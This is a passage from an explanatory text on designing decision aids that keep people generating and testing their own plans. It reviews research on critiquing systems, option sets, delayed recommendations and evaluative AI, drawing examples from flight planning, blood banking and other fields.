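Some newer tools give the dispatcher several finished plans to compare. In a 2026 announcement, Skywise describes a release of its N-Flight Planning software that computes several routes at once. Dispatchers previously compared routes using estimates. Now they can press a button to get a table of fully calculated flight plans, which they can sort by fuel, distance, cost, time or payload. Colours show which routes are valid. Dispatchers still decide what matters most and choose the route.

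This does for a whole set of routes what the sketching version did for one route at a time. Skywise doesn't make clear whether the dispatcher or the computer proposes the routes in the table, which matters a great deal for deliberation. If dispatchers enter the routes, the software evaluates their ideas, but if the computer selects them, it may leave out a good route, and a dispatcher looking at a full table may not notice.

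The cargo airline Kalitta Air tried the release on a flight from Brussels to Cincinnati, and one of its managers said it produced an optimized plan within two minutes. Skywise claims productivity gains of up to 80% and extra fuel savings of up to 10% a month. These are the vendor's best figures, and they measure speed and cost. Dispatchers could use the time saved to compare more routes or to work on the next flight. The order of the rows may also matter, as it seemed to for the pilots who looked only at the first few airports in a table the computer had sorted by flying time.

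## Designs meant to keep people generating and testing their own plans

A dispatcher who sorts a list of finished flight plans may choose well without thinking of a route himself. Some designers try to keep people more involved by changing what the computer contributes, or when. The table shows how four such designs would work for a pilot planning a route around a storm.

| Design | What the pilot does first | What the computer then adds | Likely cost |
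|---|---|---|---|
| Critiquing | Draws a route | Comments on problems with that route | The work of planning, plus interruptions |
| Set of options | Looks at the map | The best route from each class of solutions | More routes to compare |
| Delayed or on-request recommendation | Settles on a route, or decides to ask for one | One recommended route | Extra steps, which people may resent |
| Evaluative AI | Picks routes worth considering | Evidence for and against each of them, with no recommendation | The work of weighing the evidence |

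### Critiquing in the blood bank

Smith, who worked on the flight-planning experiments, also helped test critiquing with medical technologists who look for antibodies in a patient's blood. An antibody they miss before a transfusion may attack the donor's red cells.

The technologist mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells that carry known antigens, the surface markers to which antibodies bind. If cells with a particular antigen don't react, the patient probably has no antibody against it, and the technologist rules that antibody out. The antibodies that remain should account for all the reactions. This reasoning can fail because one antibody's reactions may hide another's. A weak antibody may also fail to react with cells that carry its antigen, so the usual procedure can rule out an antibody that the patient has.

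*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who had a critiquing system with a control group who had no decision support. Those with the system did the analysis themselves, and the computer pointed out errors as they worked. Across four cases, they misdiagnosed significantly less often than the control group (p < 0.000005).

The technologists with critiques still did better on one case where the computer's knowledge was not fully adequate, and the team reports that misdiagnoses fell by 31%. The 1995 paper calls this improvement only a "trend", which usually means that it did not reach statistical significance. A fall of that size could easily miss significance in a small experiment. For example, if eight of 16 people got the case wrong without critiques and three of 16 did with them, the drop would be 31 percentage points, but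 Fisher's exact test would give a two-sided p of about 0.13. If the 31% is instead a relative reduction, the effect is smaller, like a drop from half the technologists to about a third.

Guerlain and colleagues contrast this result with the trouble people usually have recovering from a partly automated aid's faulty reasoning. They attribute the result to the order of the work. Someone who has already examined the reactions has a basis for judging the computer's comment, and the computer can catch the person's slips. For instance, a technologist who has noticed that all the reactions are weak has a reason to ignore a reminder to rule out another antibody.

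The control group had no help, so this experiment shows that critiques are better than no help. In a pilot study, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues gave 32 certified technologists either a computer that critiqued their analysis or one that completed parts of it on request (*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, 1996). Completing parts of the analysis led to 29% more errors than critiquing did.

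These technologists had to ask for each piece of help, as pilots did with the constraints version of the flight-planning testbed, and asking evidently did not protect them. But the two versions differed both in who did the subtasks and in whether the computer checked the person's reasoning. A third version that did the subtasks and critiqued the rest would show which difference mattered. No aid in the blood-bank experiments named a complete diagnosis, so the experiments do not directly compare critiquing with recommending a diagnosis.

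A critic can be useful with much less knowledge than a recommender needs. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, considers critiquing systems suitable for open-ended work where designers can't build in complete knowledge, or where users are unwilling to give up the decision. A program whose only rule is that routes should stay well clear of storms can't plan a flight, but it can flag a leg that passes too close to one.

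A critiquing system with limited knowledge can still do harm. In Case 3 of the flight-planning experiment, a system that treated the forecast as certain would not have flagged the poor eastern route. It might also have flagged the turbulence on the better western route, pushing a pilot who had drawn that route towards the eastern one. In such a case, critiquing helps only if the pilot is willing to overrule a comment, which may be easier than overruling a finished plan.

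### How designers behaved when they expected a critique

Sumner, Bonnardel and Kallak (1997), in *The Cognitive Ergonomics of Knowledge-Based Design Support Systems*, looked more closely at how critiques affect people's thinking. They built a system that critiques designs for telephone menus, where callers press 1 to hear their messages, for example. Four professional designers from one company each used it for 90 minutes to extend an existing voicemail product, thinking aloud as they worked.

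The designer arranged menus and buttons on the screen, and the program checked them against its rules. One rule limited the number of options in a menu, and another required the same function to have the same key throughout. The program could check each button as the designer placed it, each menu when he moved to another, or the whole design when he asked it to. Messages appeared in a separate window, and the designer could ask for the reasoning behind a rule, change the design or record why he was breaking the rule.

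Some of the rules enforced the company's interface guidelines, which were meant to help new users, and others enforced consistency with existing products. Many of those products were older than the guidelines and did not follow them, so no design could satisfy every rule. The researchers hoped the messages would make designers think about this trade-off.

All four designers anticipated messages, with remarks such as "I know I'm going to get dinged here", and sometimes changed the design so that the message would not appear. The researchers had expected designers to react to messages after seeing them, but not to anticipate them.

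| Designer's experience | Messages shown | Messages anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 1 |
| Medium | 6 | 3 |
| High, general familiarity with voicemail | 6 | 3 |
| High, detailed knowledge of voicemail | 3 | 2 |

Designers sometimes deliberated when they anticipated a message. One highly experienced designer had four options in a menu, the maximum, and needed a fifth. Before any message appeared, the designer worked out that the problem came from copying another company's arrangement, decided the guideline was good, and planned to ask the marketing staff to drop an option for printing old documents. Only the two highly experienced designers made changes this deep, and only when they anticipated a message. Most changes in response to on-screen messages were superficial, such as renaming an option or moving it to another key.

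The less experienced designers thought less about the trade-off, considering each message briefly and always choosing consistency over the guidelines. They also seemed to avoid messages from the rule set they took to have the highest priority, even when this made no sense, and although the researchers had told them that the priorities only affected the order of the messages on the screen. A designer who works this way still generates the plan but lets the program's rules shape it, much as a person might accept a recommendation.

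However, the less experienced designers may have learned some of the program's rules while working, since they anticipated only messages they had already seen during the session. The highly experienced designers could also predict rules that the program had not yet applied.

Repeated messages caused the most annoyance. Each of the highly experienced designers got two messages about problems they had already dealt with. They had recorded their reasons for breaking the rule and expected the program to stop mentioning it for that menu, but the program could only switch off a rule for the whole session. Other messages had too little effect because designers had covered the message window or dragged it off the screen to make room for their work. Sumner and colleagues suggest marking problems on the design itself, so that each mark could also show whether the designer had already rejected the objection.

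The word "critic" may have been part of the problem. One of the highly experienced designers said "inviting criticism is not in line with my personality" and preferred to get the design right first. The researchers propose replacing the critic with two "consultants", one arguing for users and the other for marketing staff, so that designers would see a disagreement to settle rather than a list of faults to avoid.

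Thinking aloud may have encouraged the designers to talk about the program more. Sumner and colleagues doubt this and point to an earlier computer coach for algebra, where students enjoyed guessing what it would do and deliberately wrote wrong expressions to make it respond. The study is good evidence that critiques can affect people before they appear, but it can't show whether the menus were better, because it had four designers, no comparison group and no scoring of the finished menus.

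### Critiques from a language model

The telephone-menu critic could find only the faults its rules covered. A language model can comment on a plan that nobody anticipated, but it can also report faults that don't exist or miss serious ones.

Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, had participants use two language-model aids for investment decisions and compared them. With one, people first wrote out their own reasoning, and the aid based its feedback on that. The other recommended what to do.

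The aid that built on people's reasoning fitted their thinking better and led to slightly better outcomes. The recommending aid gave them more new ideas and took less mental effort, which are advantages over critiquing. A critiquing aid that improves a pilot's northern route may never show the southern one. The pilot in Case 2, who drew one southern route and never checked the winds, needed a prompt to consider another route. A designer could have the aid suggest another type of solution after commenting on the pilot's own route, but that would be a small recommendation.

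### Showing the best plan from each class

Layton and colleagues suggested in 1994 that a computer could show the best plan from each class of solutions instead of a single best plan. A pilot, for example, would see a northern and a southern route side by side and start by comparing them. They didn't test this design, and their warning about fixating on a set of suggestions applies to it.

The proposal is simplest for a single storm, which a route can pass on the left or the right. With n storms along the flight path, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so five storms give 32 classes of route and ten give 1,024, though most of these would be absurd. The program therefore has to merge or drop classes before showing any, and a wrong assumption about the weather could lead it to drop a good one.

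Showing both directions would have helped pilots who never thought of going the other way. It would probably not have been enough in Case 3, where most of the pilots who accepted the poor route had already thought of an alternative. They needed a better way to compare routes, which another route with only a one-word turbulence rating would not have provided. A set of routes designed for Case 3 would also have had to show what conditions on each route would be like if the storms strayed from the forecast.

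Tests of option sets in other settings are fairly encouraging. *Interaction design guidelines on critiquing-based recommender systems* covers three user trials, which suggest benefits from showing several options at once. The trials tested systems that recommend products and let shoppers critique them, such as by asking for something cheaper. Here the person critiques the computer, the reverse of AIDA. Shoppers who saw several products and could choose one to critique made more accurate decisions than those who saw one product at a time, especially in the first round. In later rounds they also needed less effort. A larger set can therefore save work overall, probably because people find a good starting point sooner.

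But shoppers mostly know what they want and choose from a catalogue that contains every option, while a pilot may discover what matters only by studying the routes, and the best route may not be in the set.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) tested whether people should be free to reject all of a program's suggestions. For each picture, their program produced a set of labels likely to include the correct one. In an experiment with 2,751 people, those who had to choose from the set did better than those who could also choose any other label.

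Pilots should be able to add their own routes, even though the picture experiment shows that this freedom can lead to more mistakes. That result makes sense if people who leave the set are wrong more often than the set is. A program that labels pictures can estimate how often its sets contain the right answer, because researchers can check them against thousands of pictures with known labels. A route planner has no comparable record of the best routes around storms, and its sets may be most likely to omit the best route in unusual weather, when a pilot needs help.

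How the options are displayed also matters, because a ranked set can work much like a single recommendation for someone who starts with the top option, as many pilots did with Zhang and colleagues' diversion aid.

In the US, an airline can also send traffic managers a "trajectory option set", a list of routes it would accept for a flight, with their relative costs. Smith has worked on tools for this programme and, in 2023, on how such sets can help the parties share their constraints. This keeps some of the planning with the airline, whose dispatchers have to decide in advance which alternatives they would accept and how much worse each one is.

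### Delaying the recommendation

The computer can also withhold its recommendation until the person has made a judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an influential early test of this with machine-learning advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They call such designs cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for procedures that interrupt quick judgements and make people think analytically.

In an experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal would contain fewer carbohydrates. In one design, they made their own choice before seeing the computer's recommendation and could then change it. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, and a third showed it only if they clicked for it. The experiment also included two ordinary displays that gave the recommendation with an explanation immediately, and a condition with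 no aid.

Participants accepted wrong recommendations significantly less often with the cognitive forcing designs than with the ordinary displays, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. On average, the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs may be least helpful to people who rarely think a problem through.

The study groups together three quite different interventions. Requiring people to make a choice first ensures that they have generated an answer, but they can spend a 30-second wait doing nothing, and a button relies on them to notice that they need help. The reduction in overreliance does not show that people considered more alternatives, since they could have rejected a recommendation by sticking to their first idea.

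In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which participants judged whether defendants were guilty of various crimes. Participants received support from what they believed was an automated system, either before or after giving their own judgement. Incorrect support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making their own.

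This supports the claim in Smith and colleagues' 1997 article that early suggestions have a stronger influence. The defendants' cases were much simpler than flight plans, though, and participants only had to give a verdict. A pilot who has to draw a route first would also do some of the evaluation that drawing seems to encourage.

Making people commit to an answer before seeing advice can lead them to reject good advice as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with a computer's help. Those who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the computer, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. Recording a provisional finding did not make them slower overall.

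Whether less agreement is an improvement depends on how good the advice is. Suppose a computer is right in 90 of 100 cases, and recording a judgement first makes people ten percentage points less likely to accept its advice, right or wrong. They accept nine fewer good suggestions and one fewer bad one. This may not be a loss, because someone who rejects a good plan may have an equally good one of their own. But the time taken to record a judgement is easier to justify when the computer is often wrong or when a wrong plan would be far more harmful than a slightly inefficient one.

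A radiologist can enter a provisional finding in a moment, but drawing a complete route before seeing a suggestion takes much longer, and a crew in an emergency may not have the time. Aids that support diversion planning throughout a flight partly avoid this problem by letting pilots form a view while nothing is wrong.

An aid can also respond to the choice a person would probably have made, without asking for it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), a computer predicted the person's likely choice and explained how its own recommendation differed. In an experiment with 628 people, those who received these explanations became better at making the decisions alone than those who received ordinary ones, and their decisions with the aid were no less accurate. This design could save the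 time needed to enter a first choice, but the person still sees a recommendation at once, and the prediction may be wrong for an expert who is thinking of something unusual.

### Giving advice only on request

An aid that waits for a request annoys people less, but some never ask or ask too late. In the 2004 experiment *Comparative Impact of Guidelines, Clinical Data, and Decision Support on Prescribing Decisions*, clinicians worked through simulated cases on a website and chose whether to open the available help. They used the antibiotic guidelines in about a third of cases, and microbiology reports or the computer's decision support in about two thirds.

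The decision support significantly improved decisions when clinicians used it, so designers need to consider both how much an aid helps and how often people open it. An aid that prevents ten errors per 100 cases when used would prevent fewer than seven if clinicians opened it in a random two thirds of cases. It would prevent more if they opened it mainly for hard cases, and fewer if the mistakes came mostly from the most confident clinicians and they didn't open it.

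Timing is also a problem for critiques given on request. *Embedding Computer-Based Critics in the Contexts of Design* (Fischer, Nakakoji and colleagues, 1993) reports a study in which designers could ask a program to check their work. The designers often waited until they thought the design was finished, when fixing a basic fault took far too much effort. Someone drawing a route around a storm might ask for comments only after working out all the waypoints and altitudes, and then prefer to adjust the route rather than start again on the other side of the storm.

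The telephone-menu system checked each menu when the designer moved on to the next. This timing may suit planning better than commenting on every click, which interrupts the user, or waiting for a request, which the user may forget to make. A flight-planning aid could comment when the pilot finishes a leg or a rough outline, before he has put much work into the details.

### Evidence for and against each option

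The computer can also leave out the recommendation, as Tim Miller (2023) proposes in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* In his design, which he calls evaluative AI, the person considers possible decisions and the computer gives evidence for and against each one.

Miller argues that recommendations take control away from the decision-maker and do not match the way people decide. People tend to think of a few possible answers and look for reasons to keep or drop each one, but an aid that recommends and explains an answer gives reasons for that answer only. People may also ignore an aid they don't trust, or not read the explanation from one they do. He expects people to use their own expertise more when the computer helps them compare possible answers instead of asking them to accept or reject its choice.

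The sketching version of the flight-planning testbed already worked somewhat like evaluative AI. The main difference is that evaluative AI also sorts the data into reasons for and against an option.

One way to do this is weight of evidence, a measure of how much a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over its opposite. For evidence e and hypothesis h, the weight is

log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ].

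The weight is positive when the evidence is more likely if h is true than if h is false, and negative when it is less likely. Suppose h is that a gap between two storms will stay open. The storms have stopped growing, which in this invented example happens 60% of the time when a gap stays open and 20% of the time when it closes. Using natural logarithms, the weight is log 3, or about +1.1. The winds are also pushing the storms together, which happens 10% of the time when a gap stays open and 40% when it closes, so the weight of that evidence is log 0.25, or about −1.4.

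If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the pilot can add their weights to get −0.3. Starting from even odds, this gives a 43% chance that the gap stays open. The pilot can also see that growth and wind support opposite conclusions, which a recommendation to avoid the gap would not show on its own.

However, adding up the weights can turn the display back into a recommendation. If the aid shows total scores for three routes, a pilot in a hurry can take the highest without weighing the evidence, even though the computer has technically recommended nothing. To prevent this, a designer might show the separate pieces of evidence without a total, but this gives the pilot more work and perhaps leads to more mistakes in combining them.

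Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version based on weight of evidence. People who received evidence for and against the possible answers made more accurate decisions and relied less on the computer than people who received a recommendation. They also did better than people who received only an explanation. They were, however, slightly more likely to reject the computer's view when it was right (underreliance). The evidence display evidently changed how people used the aid rather than only slowing them down.

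Results from language models are less favourable. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), 80 online workers checked whether claims were true. Those who read a language model's verdict and explanation worked faster than those who used a search engine and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong.

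The researchers then had the model explain both why the claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced overreliance, but people did not do significantly better than those using a search engine. One of the two explanations has to support a false conclusion, and it can sound plausible. That may mislead readers who would have been right to follow a single explanation. The arguments for and against a route would have the same weakness if the model wrote them without checking them against fuel and weather data.

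In both experiments, people chose from answers they were given. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how people evaluate options, but little about whether evaluative AI leads them to think of more. Someone who never considers a southern detour will not ask for evidence about it unless the aid also lists options.

Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *"It makes you think"*, kept the computer's suggestion but added short "provocations" that criticised it and mentioned alternatives. Twenty-four people drew up shortlists using generative AI, some with provocations and some without. The provocations could prompt people to think critically about the suggestions and their own way of working. How people felt about the provocations depended partly on how urgent and important the task was, and on whether they could act on the comment.

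A remark such as "this route assumes that the storm stays on its forecast track" would be more useful to a pilot than a general warning that the computer can make mistakes, because he can zoom in on the storm and check how much room the route leaves. This remark is similar to the question that the sketching pilots in Case 1 asked themselves at Dupree. But designers have to know that forecast errors matter before they can program it. A language model that produces it unprompted may also produce several irrelevant remarks, which pilots would soon learn to skip.
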